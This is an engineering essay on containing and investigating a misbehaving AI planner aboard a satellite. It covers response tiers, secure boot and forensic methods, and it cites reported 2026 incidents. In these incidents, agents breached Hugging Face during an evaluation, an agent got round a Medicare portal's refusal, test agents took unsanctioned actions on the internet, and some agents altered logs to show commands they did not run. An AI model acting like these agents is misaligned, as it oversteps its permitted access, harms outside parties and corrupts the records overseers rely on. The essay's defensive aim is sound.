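Bailey and Tinney list a longer sequence for a future version of SpaceCOP: log, alert, collect, restrict, isolate and recover. They want each mission to tailor its responses. The sequence for the example satellite could look like this.

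| Response | Action | What it protects | What it can damage | Who may start it without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the firing and its context | Evidence | Storage space | Any detector |
| Alert | Put a summary first in the queue for the next pass | Operators' time to react | Operators' attention, if false alarms are common | Any detector |
| Collect | Record all the planner's inputs and messages for ten minutes | Details that routine logs omit | Processor time, power and storage | A detector, within a fixed budget |
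| Restrict | Refuse the planner's requests but let it run | Thrusters, schedule and clock | Images that the planner would have taken | A rule that operators approved in advance |
| Isolate | Pause the planner and close its channels | All other components | Any function that depends on the planner | Fault management, if two independent signals agree |
| Recover | Restart from trusted software, or enter safe mode | The whole vehicle | Evidence in memory, manoeuvres and science | Fault management if the vehicle is in danger; otherwise operators |

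Restricting the component is the first response that can lose images. Jero and colleagues suggest keeping a simpler, less efficient version of a function to switch to after a compromise. Here, the simpler version could be a fixed list of targets from the ground, which would keep the camera working without the planner.

Refusing new requests doesn't affect commands that the planner has already placed in the on-board schedule. The enforcement point should hold those entries too, and it can find them because the scheduler keeps the planner's name on each one.

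To isolate the planner, the operating system should pause it rather than terminate it. A paused process keeps its memory, which may contain the plan that led to the firing. Pausing works best if the planner runs as a separate process that other applications cannot access.

A component that can send messages in the planner's name could also abuse these responses to get a healthy planner suspended, so automatic restriction depends on authenticating the sender.

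### Conflicts with fault management

NASA's *cFS Training* describes a Health and Safety application that makes sure critical tasks check in. If the security function pauses the planner, the planner stops checking in, and a health monitor may restart it. The restart erases the planner's memory and sets it running again. The security function then pauses it again, and the cycle repeats.

LeoDOS's *Fault tolerance*, the documentation of a project based on cFS, describes an escalation in which several faults in one application lead to a processor reset, and repeated processor resets lead to a power-on reset that clears persistent storage. This is sensible for a faulty program, but if the monitor counts each pause as a fault, repeated pauses could trigger the power-on reset and erase the evidence, even though both mechanisms worked as designed.

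Conflicting actions can also endanger the vehicle. The security function might block the thrusters just when the attitude application needs them to slow the reaction wheels.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state*, part of the SPARTA catalogue, therefore calls for a single system that integrates security response with fault management. It classifies any security response that is incompatible with fault management as unsafe and rules out running it automatically. On the example satellite, the security function could send fault management a request to pause the planner. Fault management would check that the satellite can operate without the planner, pause it, and prevent the health monitor from restarting it.

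Safe mode needs particular care. The Aerospace Corporation's *Using fault management system against you* warns that some spacecraft in safe mode accept more kinds of command, relax their checks on command times and send less telemetry. An intruder may trigger safe mode for these reasons. Jero and colleagues add that an intruder may be able to disable safe mode or survive in the software that still runs during it.

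The Aerospace Corporation recommends a separate cyber-safe mode in which the spacecraft shuts down nonessential functions and runs validated software from memory that normal flight software can't change. Authentication and encryption stay on.

### Automatic blocking or human approval

The main argument for automatic blocking is speed. According to *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (2025), many small satellites still send raw logs to operators, who can take hours to detect an intrusion. In that time, an intruder might hide the traces or turn the satellite. Bailey and Tinney expect capable attackers to act when telemetry is hard to get, and call automatic response essential.

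Ear and colleagues used a laboratory space testbed to recreate three real attacks and test several countermeasures, including an on-board program that allows some commands and blocks others. Together, the countermeasures largely stopped a denial-of-service attack, but the result doesn't show how much the blocking contributed. In their example, the program allows commands that conform to the CCSDS telecommand protocol and blocks those that try to reach the operating system. A well-formed thruster command from the planner could pass both rules.

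The case for human approval is that software may misread the situation. *Space AI* (2025) recommends that on-board systems handle frequent, well-understood anomalies and leave ambiguous ones to operators. An unexplained thruster firing is ambiguous. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) describes a stricter rule at the second level of its scale, where the on-board system may diagnose a fault and plan a remedy, but an operator has to start the remedy. Under that rule, the planner would keep all its abilities until at least 04:45.

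Bailey and Tinney also want missions to define acceptable risk before software blocks commands or quarantines files. They propose using machine learning to choose the response to each indicator. This would give a second learned component authority over the first. A fixed table of responses is also easier to check.

The two positions are compatible if the mission automates only the responses it can reverse. Operators can release a paused planner at 04:45 after losing a few images, but they can't restore erased memory or go back and perform a missed collision-avoidance manoeuvre.

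### A rule for deciding when to act

Let $p$ be the probability that the planner is really misusing the thrusters. Let $H$ be the harm that a response avoids if it is, and $C$ the cost of the response if the alarm is false. The satellite should act when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

A response also costs images when the alarm is real, so $H$ has to be the harm avoided minus that cost.

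The values here are invented and measured in hours of imaging. If the misuse is real, further firings before 04:45 will waste propellant worth 300 hours. Suspending the planner's permissions would lose 3 hours and prevent 80% of the harm, or 240 hours. The estimate is below 100% because the command's route to the thruster is unknown and may still be open. Safe mode would prevent all the harm but lose 48 hours, because operators need two days to restore normal work.

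| Response | $H$ | $C$ | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the planner's permissions | 240 − 3 = 237 | 3 | 1.25% |
| Enter safe mode | 300 − 48 = 252 | 48 | 16% |

With one real misuse a month, 96% of the alarms from a detector limited to thruster commands would be real. With one a year, the share falls to 69%. At 69%, both responses satisfy the rule:

$$0.69 \times 237 \approx 164 > 0.31 \times 3 \approx 1$$

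$$0.69 \times 252 \approx 174 > 0.31 \times 48 \approx 15$$

This doesn't mean that the satellite should enter safe mode. It can suspend the planner first, and safe mode then has to be worth its additional cost. If the misuse is real, safe mode improves the outcome by only 15 hours (252 − 237). If the alarm is false, it costs another 45 hours (48 − 3). The threshold for going further is therefore

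$$\frac{45}{45+15} = 75\%$$

The satellite should suspend the planner at either figure, 69% or 96%, but enter safe mode only at the higher one. The decision about safe mode therefore depends on a guess, because nobody knows how often a planner will misuse thrusters.

A planned manoeuvre can change the result. If operators have scheduled a firing at 05:10 to avoid debris, safe mode would cancel it. If missing the firing adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing three years of imaging, the expected loss rises by 26 hours. The expected loss from safe mode is then 71 hours greater than from suspension, but safe mode prevents only 60 more hours of harm, so no value of $p$ would justify it.

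Engineers can calculate these thresholds on the ground and upload them as a small table, with separate entries for periods when a manoeuvre is due.

### What to save before a restart

Restarting the planner erases its working memory, and the type of reset determines what else is lost. According to NASA, a processor reset preserves the Critical Data Store and the log of exceptions and resets, while a power-on reset clears the data store and logs. A processor reset therefore keeps some evidence but also any altered state, which is how Vanlyssel and colleagues' test application resumed its behaviour. A power-on reset removes both that evidence and the altered state, but files in non-volatile memory remain and load again.

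Engineers should test whether a crash restarts only the application or resets the whole processor. Each entry in the cFS startup script has a setting for this, but NASA's training slides are inconsistent about what its values mean. According to one slide, zero resets the processor and any other value restarts only the application. The example script on the next slide reverses these meanings. If a mission follows the wrong explanation, a crash in the planner could reset the whole computer.

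With the planner's requests blocked, the satellite can save the evidence to protected storage in this order:

1. **Logs.** The log service seals the latest records with a new digest and protects those around the firing from deletion. Ten minutes of records take up about 3.8 megabytes.
2. **Permissions.** The satellite saves the planner's capabilities, its rule table and its pending schedule entries. If the restriction will change any of these, the satellite has to copy them first. They amount to a few kilobytes.
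3. **Model files.** The satellite hashes the planner's program, learned weights and settings. The ground already has the approved versions, so only files with a different hash need copying. The planner's saved state exists only on board and always needs a copy.
4. **Memory.** The satellite pauses the planner, if it hasn't already, and copies its memory and the contents of its processor registers.

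A paused planner's memory can be copied after the smaller records, because it stays unchanged until a restart and takes the longest to copy. The smaller records are then already safe if an unexpected reset interrupts the work. On ordinary computers, investigators often copy memory first because it disappears soonest. If the satellite can't pause the planner, memory should be copied before the model files.

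If the planner uses 64 megabytes of memory, sending its contents to the ground at 1 megabit per second takes 8.5 minutes, slightly longer than one 8-minute pass, so the satellite should send the alert, the permissions and the hashes first. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted* recommends that missions set a time limit for getting such data to the ground, where analysts can combine it with ground records.

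The tool that copies the evidence can itself be dangerous. cFS has a Memory Manager application that can read and write memory, and Jero and colleagues warn that such general memory access bypasses isolation. The service that saves the evidence should be able to read the planner's memory but not write to it.

If the vehicle needs an immediate reset to survive, fault management shouldn't delay it to copy the evidence. The Aerospace Corporation puts vehicle safety and continued operation first in its order of responses.

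### Secure boot

After a restart, the satellite has to load unaltered software. In NASA's description of cFS, the boot program selects an image (a complete copy of the software) using flags and a checksum. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an intruder who replaces the image can calculate a new one. Secure boot uses digital signatures instead.

Torres, Govotski and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Applying COTS Secure, Resilient Boot and Update Capabilities*, applied secure boot to three generations of commercial processor platforms. It works as a chain:

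1. A small program in permanent, read-only memory checks and decrypts the first bootloader.
2. The bootloader checks and decrypts the system image.
3. If either check fails, the computer resets and tries the next stored image.

Permanent fuses in the chip hold a hash of the public key, so an intruder can't substitute another key. The stored images include one for safe mode and a "golden" image for recovery. Over 100 boots, the security checks added an average of 17.41 milliseconds. The increase was 63.32 milliseconds with the fallback to other images included, so boot time is a poor reason to leave out secure boot.

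The chain ends at the system image, and the team has left extending it to individual applications for future work. If the planner's program and weights are outside the image, the program that loads them has to check their signatures. The startup script needs the same protection.

Torres and colleagues' design also lets application code reset the computer and change the registers that select the next image. The planner must not have this access, because it could return the satellite to an older image that has a valid signature and a known flaw. A mission that buys a commercial platform also has to trust the manufacturer's boot program, which it often can't inspect, and may be unable to replace outdated cryptography in orbit.

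An image with a valid signature can still contain malicious code, because the signature shows only that the image is the approved one. Jero and colleagues point out that after a supply-chain attack, the malicious code may be part of the image and return after every restart. The only remedy may then be an update from the ground. For this they recommend a "root of recovery", a mechanism such as a separate processor that is isolated from the main software and can maintain contact and install updates.

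Torres and colleagues divide each update into pieces of 4,092 bytes, each with a 4-byte checksum, so the ground can resend only the damaged pieces. At 9.6 kilobits per second, one piece takes about 3.4 seconds to send. A whole 20-megabyte image takes about 4.6 hours, which would be spread over four weeks at ten minutes of contact a day. The new image goes into an empty slot, and the old one stays available until the ground confirms that the update works.

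Signatures from the ground can't protect the planner's saved state, because the planner writes it in orbit. The simplest option is to discard the state and send a new target list. If the state is too valuable to lose, operators can restore the version whose digest the ground received at the 01:35 pass, provided that the satellite kept a copy. They should still check its contents, because the digest can't show whether the planner had already saved something harmful by then.

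### Returning authority to the planner

The planner should restart without any permission to act. Before operators restore its authority, they should confirm that:

- the system image and the planner's program, weights and settings have valid signatures and are the intended versions
- the startup script, the rule table and the planner's channels match the approved configuration
- the saved state is new or has passed its checks
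- the route by which the 03:12 command reached the thruster is closed, and a test has confirmed this
- the analysis of the preserved evidence has identified a cause, and the remedy addresses it
- two people have approved the return

If the model fired the thruster without having been tampered with, its weights will pass every signature check. In that case, operators have to retrain the model or permanently narrow its permissions.

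Operators can then restore the planner's authority in stages. For the first day, the planner makes plans that the satellite records but doesn't carry out. Next it may capture images, then request pointing, and finally write to the schedule. Each permission expires after a day unless operators renew it, so a missed pass reduces the planner's authority. If operators never find the cause, they can limit the planner to proposing plans for approval on the ground, although some targets will be under cloud by the time the approval reaches the satellite.

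## Investigating an incident afterwards

With the planner suspended and the evidence saved, the operators need to find out why thruster 2 fired at 03:12. The thruster driver's record lists the planner as the requester, but that record could be accurate, forged or corrupted.

### From question to finding

Investigators need questions they can answer with evidence. "What is wrong with the AI?" is too vague, but for the example satellite they could ask what opened the valve at 03:12:07, which component sent the command (if there was one), and why no control stopped it. Writing these questions down at the start makes it harder for investigators to drift towards other questions just because the surviving logs cover them.

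METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had seven agreed questions, including which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants inquiries to examine whether training reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The satellite's operators need the narrower inquiry first, because the command's route to the thruster may still be open.

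The rest of the work follows this order:

1. Secure the sources. Investigators copy the ground's records as well as the satellite's, including uploads, approvals, staff logins and antenna logs. For each copy, they note who made it, when, and its hash. People whose own work is under examination shouldn't hold the only copy.
2. Verify the logs. The cryptographic checks reveal altered or missing records, but not an action that no log recorded.
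3. Build a timeline. Each entry needs a source and a likely error, and investigators mark the times that they estimated.
4. List rival explanations and what each one predicts. An intruder who can forge every record would explain any evidence at all, so the list has to state which abilities it assumes.
5. Test the explanations against evidence on which their predictions differ.
6. State the confidence in each finding separately, along with the evidence that would change it.

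### A machine that nobody can seize

An investigator on the ground can switch off a suspect computer, remove its drive and copy it with equipment that prevents writing to the original, but in orbit the suspect computer has to copy and transmit its own evidence. In a talk included in the report by Abbasi and colleagues, Knut Eckstein of ESA identifies the lack of a "return to base" as one of the few things that really set spacecraft apart. Drones and aircraft can be connected by cable during maintenance, whereas a spacecraft always depends on its radio links.

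The satellite also keeps recording during the inquiry, and new records gradually replace old ones. If investigators request the wrong data, they lose part of a pass. They therefore have to rank their questions by how much they would learn from the answer and how many bytes it needs. The data sizes below are partly assumptions.

| Question | Evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Did the thruster really fire? | Valve current, tank pressure and gyroscope readings | 200 kB |
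| Which component sent the command? | The driver's records and the planner's capabilities | 5 kB |
| Was the approved software running? | Hashes of the program, weights and settings | 0.1 kB |
| What did the planner ask for? | Six AI records from before the firing | 120 kB |
| What else happened at that time? | Complete log for ten minutes | 3.8 MB |
| What was in the planner's memory? | The saved copy | 64 MB |

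At 1 megabit per second, everything except the memory arrives within 33 seconds. On a CubeSat with a downlink of 9.6 kilobits per second and ten minutes of contact a day, the answers to the top four questions would take four and a half minutes to download, the ten-minute log more than five days, and the memory about three months. Investigators of an incident on such a satellite might have to reach a conclusion without seeing the memory.

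Some evidence is outside the satellite altogether. If thruster 2 pushes with a force $F$ of 5 millinewtons for a time $t$ of two seconds, and the satellite has a mass $m$ of 10 kilograms, its velocity changes by

$$\Delta v = \frac{Ft}{m} = \frac{0.005 \times 2}{10} = 0.001\ \text{m/s}$$

This small change in speed moves the satellite 1.8 km in a week if it is made along the direction of travel. Ground tracking can measure the drift, and no on-board program can fake the satellite's orbit. But uncertainty about air drag could hide the drift for the first few days, so tracking is better for confirming a conclusion than for reaching one quickly.

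### Four explanations for the firing

The investigators start with four possible causes: a hardware fault, an operator's error, an intruder, and a planner that exceeded its authority. The table shows what they would expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | Hardware fault | Operator error | Intruder | Planner exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission records | No change and no decision about a firing | A mistaken approval or rule change by a genuine operator | A change without an approval, or use of a stolen key | No rule that permits the firing |
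| Messages | No thruster command | A command from the ground or the on-board schedule, in an operator's name | A command whose stated sender doesn't match its channel or key | A command on the planner's own channel |
| Process data | Normal, perhaps with memory errors | Normal | A new program, a changed hash or an unexplained restart | Approved hashes and no unexpected programs |
| Model inputs and output | An ordinary plan | An ordinary plan | False inputs, or a plan that doesn't contain the command | Sound inputs, and a thruster request in the model's output |
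| Physical telemetry | A valve that opens without drive current, or a slow leak | A normal two-second firing | A normal two-second firing | A normal two-second firing |

Physical telemetry can confirm or exclude many hardware faults, but it can't distinguish between the other three explanations, because the valve responds identically to any valid command. A faulty valve also wouldn't explain the driver's record. For a hardware fault to explain both the open valve and the record, something like a memory error would have to make the driver open the valve and log the planner's name.

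Operator error is easier to check because the ground has its own records. For example, if two people approved a firing for 05:12 and somebody typed 03:12, the upload would not match the approval, and the command would have come from the on-board schedule.

The explanations can also overlap. An engineer may have left the planner with access it should never have had, and the planner may later have used it. An intruder could plant a false note in the planner's saved data, and the planner, itself unaltered, would then send a genuine request. It helps to record what started the event separately from what allowed it to succeed, because investigators who have to choose a single cause may repair only one of the two.

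### A conclusive log set and an inconclusive one

Suppose investigators carry out the inquiry on two versions of the satellite. Satellite A has the separate processes, channels and protected logs that earlier sections recommend, while Satellite B runs unmodified cFS.

| Evidence | Satellite A | Satellite B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission records | The planner holds a direct channel to the thruster driver, left over from ground tests; the driver counted one more firing than the enforcement point approved | The mission's rules forbid the planner to use thrusters, but nothing on board enforces them |
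| Messages | The driver received the command on that leftover channel, and only the planner holds the sending end | A well-formed thruster command on the shared bus, and an event report that names the planner |
| Process data | All hashes match, and the saved memory contains the approved program and weights | The hashes match at 04:45, but the planner restarted at 03:14 |
| Model inputs and output | The model's output at 03:12:05 requests the firing; every input comes from a working sensor or a signed upload | The planner's own log shows an ordinary plan, and nobody saved the inputs |
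| Physical telemetry | Valve current for 2.0 seconds and a matching rotation | Valve current for 2.0 seconds and a matching rotation |

On satellite A, the valve current and the command rule out a leak. The ground's records contain no upload that ordered a firing, so no operator scheduled it by mistake. An intruder elsewhere on the satellite could not have used the planner's channel, and the memory and inputs contain no sign of an intruder inside the planner. The request appears in the model's own output, so the software around the model didn't add it.

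The investigation found that the planner exceeded its authority. This was possible because of an engineering mistake, as someone forgot to remove the test channel before launch. The planner did not escalate its privileges, because it had had access to the channel since launch.

Satellite B's records rule out a leaking valve but little else. Another application could have sent the command and issued the event report under the planner's number, as the experiments by Vanlyssel and colleagues showed. The planner's log contains an ordinary plan, but a compromised planner could have written that too. The restart erased the memory that might have settled the question. Downloading more logs won't help, because the satellite never recorded what the investigators need.

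Bayes' rule shows why the two cases differ. For evidence $E$, it gives

$$\frac{P(\text{planner}\mid E)}{P(\text{intruder}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{planner})}{P(E\mid\text{intruder})} \times \frac{P(\text{planner})}{P(\text{intruder})}$$

Suppose the investigators initially think the planner and an intruder elsewhere on board are equally likely to be responsible. On satellite B, an event report naming the planner might have a 90% chance of appearing if the planner is responsible, and an 80% chance if an intruder is responsible and wants to shift the blame. The report raises the probability that the planner did it only from 50% to 53%. On satellite A, a command on the planner's own channel might have a 99% chance of appearing if the planner sent it and a 2% chance if the intruder did, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. These percentages are guesses, but the conclusion depends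 mainly on whether somebody else could have produced the same record.

The finding for satellite B should be that a command opened the valve and that its sender is unknown. Operators may still decide to restrict the planner, but they should record this as a precaution rather than as the result of the inquiry, because otherwise nobody will keep looking for an intruder.

### Replaying the planner

Satellite A's records show that the planner requested a firing, but not why. A replay can help engineers find the reason. They load the approved model on the ground, give it the inputs that the satellite recorded, and compare its output with the original. They also have to supply the recorded replies from other programs. If the planner queried an orbit-prediction program at 03:11, for example, a fresh reply from that program could change the plan.

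Abbasi and colleagues call for test beds that let researchers move between pure simulation, real hardware connected to a simulation, and unmodified flight firmware. Investigators can use the same range of setups to replay an incident. An ordinary computer is a cheap and fast place to start, and a spare flight computer is a good next step when the outputs don't match.

One reason for a mismatch is sampling, the model's random choice among possible outputs. The original seed reproduces the choice only if the software uses its random numbers in the same order. Without the seed, engineers have to run the model many times. If it requests a firing in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no firing in 20 runs is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need

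$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 149$$

runs. A handful of uneventful replays is therefore poor evidence that the planner was innocent.

Hardware differences can also change the result, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the order matter. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and Plan A has a score of 100.0 plus five bonuses of 0.04. If the computer adds the bonuses one at a time, each sum of 100.04 rounds back to 100.0, so the final score is 100.0. If it adds the bonuses together first, they come to 0.2 and the final score is 100.2. Plan B scores 100.1, so it beats Plan A only when the bonuses are added one at a time.

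Real processors keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and a ground computer may divide the work differently from a flight computer. In a language model, one changed word becomes part of the input for everything after it, so a tiny rounding difference can lead to a completely different plan.

If the replay succeeds and the model requests a firing in 31 of 200 runs, the engineers know that the unaltered model can produce this request from these inputs, but they don't know why. The model may have learned in training to request a firing whenever the altitude estimate drops. It may have got the idea from a misleading note in its saved data. Or it may have been trying to reach an orbit that puts more targets in view. Any of these could lead to 31 requests in 200 runs, so reproducing the action doesn't prove intent.

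Replays are more informative when engineers change one input at a time. If the firings stop when they delete a saved note, the note was part of the cause, and they should find out who wrote it. If the firings stop only when a different orbit would bring no extra targets, the model's requests depend on what the manoeuvre would achieve. This is the strongest evidence of purpose a replay can give, but it is still only a pattern in the outputs. Asking the replayed copy to explain itself adds little, because it has no memory of the incident and will generate new text.

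Investigators can complete much of their work without determining intent, because the planner's command was unauthorised whatever its cause. The replay helps them choose between deleting a bad note and retraining a model, which is much harder.

### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face incident

A long and accurate timeline of what an AI agent did may contain nothing that identifies the agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them.

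The identification came from comparing records that OpenAI and Hugging Face held separately. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on the company's research systems, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The next day, they found login credentials for Hugging Face among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

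OpenAI then invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion reached. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from allowing such inquiries affected its judgement calls in editing.

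A reader commenting on the post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for these terms. The reader wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The criticism of the inquiry's limits is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

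The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on a shared server. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

It took three checks to find out whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a much simpler search for agents that used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

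One failure in 100 implies, with 95% confidence, that at least about 95% of the messages came from agents in the set. METR estimates that it could read only a little over 90% of the board activity, because some transcripts end early and others lost material when the agents' computing environments reset.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The errors are larger where known times are far apart, so the timeline is reliable for the order of the main events but less reliable for showing which of two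 agents acted first when they acted at nearly the same time.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR counted agents as taking part if they attacked Hugging Face's systems or did clearly supporting work, such as looking for exposed credentials. The AI model that applied this definition to the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR says that its AI assistants made mistakes, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could in principle have been deceptive. It found no specific case of lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

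OpenAI's report includes a test of whether task difficulty led agents to use the board. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. If difficulty made no difference, about 22% of the tasks discussed on the board should have come from that group, but 93% did. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because they couldn't solve their tasks. Time may be part of the reason, because OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join in.

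The two reports differ on the motive. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Both organisations had access to the agents' written reasoning, but it evidently wasn't enough to establish the motive.

OpenAI and METR also differ on whether agents altered the record. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs visible to its graders and monitors. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The two organisations may be referring to different records, but an investigator who relied only on OpenAI's statement would trust the transcripts more than METR does.

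METR also doesn't know why many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, so some agents could have edited the board before it was copied, though METR thinks this is unlikely.

The researchers couldn't replay the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in its commercial products. It also ran recorded transcripts through an automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These experiments help in judging safeguards, but they don't establish why the original agents acted as they did.

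OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents using a server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

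### Late discovery of the Medicare access

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident uncovered another incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused the agent's request, and the agent then found a way round the restriction. Officials believe the agent saw no personal medical information.

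Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline of the incident from news reports and company statements. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI found the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. It sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The responsible agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

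The Australian government's own systems did not detect the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the investigation would examine why. The investigation was still under way in late September.

Discovering an incident eight weeks after it happened would be a serious problem for the example satellite, because it keeps its complete log for only two weeks. The digests, urgent records and AI records on the ground would survive. These total 1.9 gigabytes a year, so the mission can easily store them until the satellite re-enters the atmosphere.

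Keeping the logs lets operators search them again when they learn something new. If the inquiry finds that the planner used a leftover test channel at 03:12, operators should look for earlier commands on that channel. The planner may have used it in March, for a purpose nobody noticed.

### Lessons for spacecraft

Comparing separately held records should work just as well in orbit. Two companies recognised the same credentials, account and server name by doing this. A satellite operator can compare the enforcement point's approvals with the driver's firings, its own log with a partner's, and the reported firing with the tracked orbit.

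METR's completeness test is also easy to apply to satellites, and satellite investigators may need it more. Because the downlink is narrow, they are likely to request only records that fit their suspicions. This can miss activity, as OpenAI's first search for signs of intrusion did. To check for gaps, they can reserve a little downlink capacity for a random sample. A hundred records with their proofs take up 54 kilobytes, which the example satellite can send in less than half a second. If investigators can't trace several of those records to a known request, they should stop assuming that the records they selected are complete.

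The operator should also keep an isolated copy of every model version that has flown. Restricting access to the Hugging Face model was sensible containment, but it meant METR had only transcripts and couldn't rerun the model with different inputs. A satellite operator already has the approved weights on the ground, so keeping a copy takes almost no extra work.

Investigators shouldn't expect the component to report itself or other on-board AI components. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

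An inquiry into the example satellite would have far less to read than the Hugging Face inquiry. METR needed AI assistants because it had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts. The satellite's planner produces about eight AI records an hour, so people can read all the records from the hours before the firing themselves. This avoids the awkwardness of using one model to judge another's conduct.

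Satellite investigators also can't count on a second chance to collect data. METR received its nearly complete set of transcripts on 15 August, 33 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, because OpenAI still had them. By then the example satellite would have overwritten its complete log, unless someone had protected the right records on the first day. Its operators should protect far more records than they expect to need, and allow the surplus to be overwritten once the timeline is complete.

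The participation figures are also a poor guide to how a planner will behave. Most of the agents at OpenAI were instances of an experimental research model. In the evaluation, they had to exploit software, many had tasks that no model had solved, and the usual safeguards were absent. A planner that photographs wildfires has different training and pressures. However, an engineer could check whether it ever receives a task it can't complete by permitted means, such as photographing a target that always needs a tilt of 48 degrees, and what it requests when that happens.

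## Testing the component and auditing the controls

Engineers don't have to wait for an incident to learn what the planner requests when a target always needs a tilt of 48 degrees. They can give it that target in a simulator before launch. If the planner keeps to its rules, they have learned something about the planner but nothing about the enforcement point, which had nothing to refuse. An auditor therefore has three separate questions to answer:

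- Does the AI component stay within its authority?
- If it does not, do the controls hold?
- Does the record prove what happened?

A good result for the planner's behaviour, the controls or the log does not show that the other two are sound. A well-behaved planner can fly on a satellite with no working controls, and a strong enforcement point can keep a log that nobody can verify.

### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

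Most public evidence on the first question concerns AI agents on computer networks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents try to break into simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI made 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

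Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several they could not but, as OpenAI notes, didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

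The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, and is now building one.

AISI then studied the behaviour in simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a hard cyber task had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every computer and person, so the agents could not reach a real network. The researchers again switched off the cyber classifiers.

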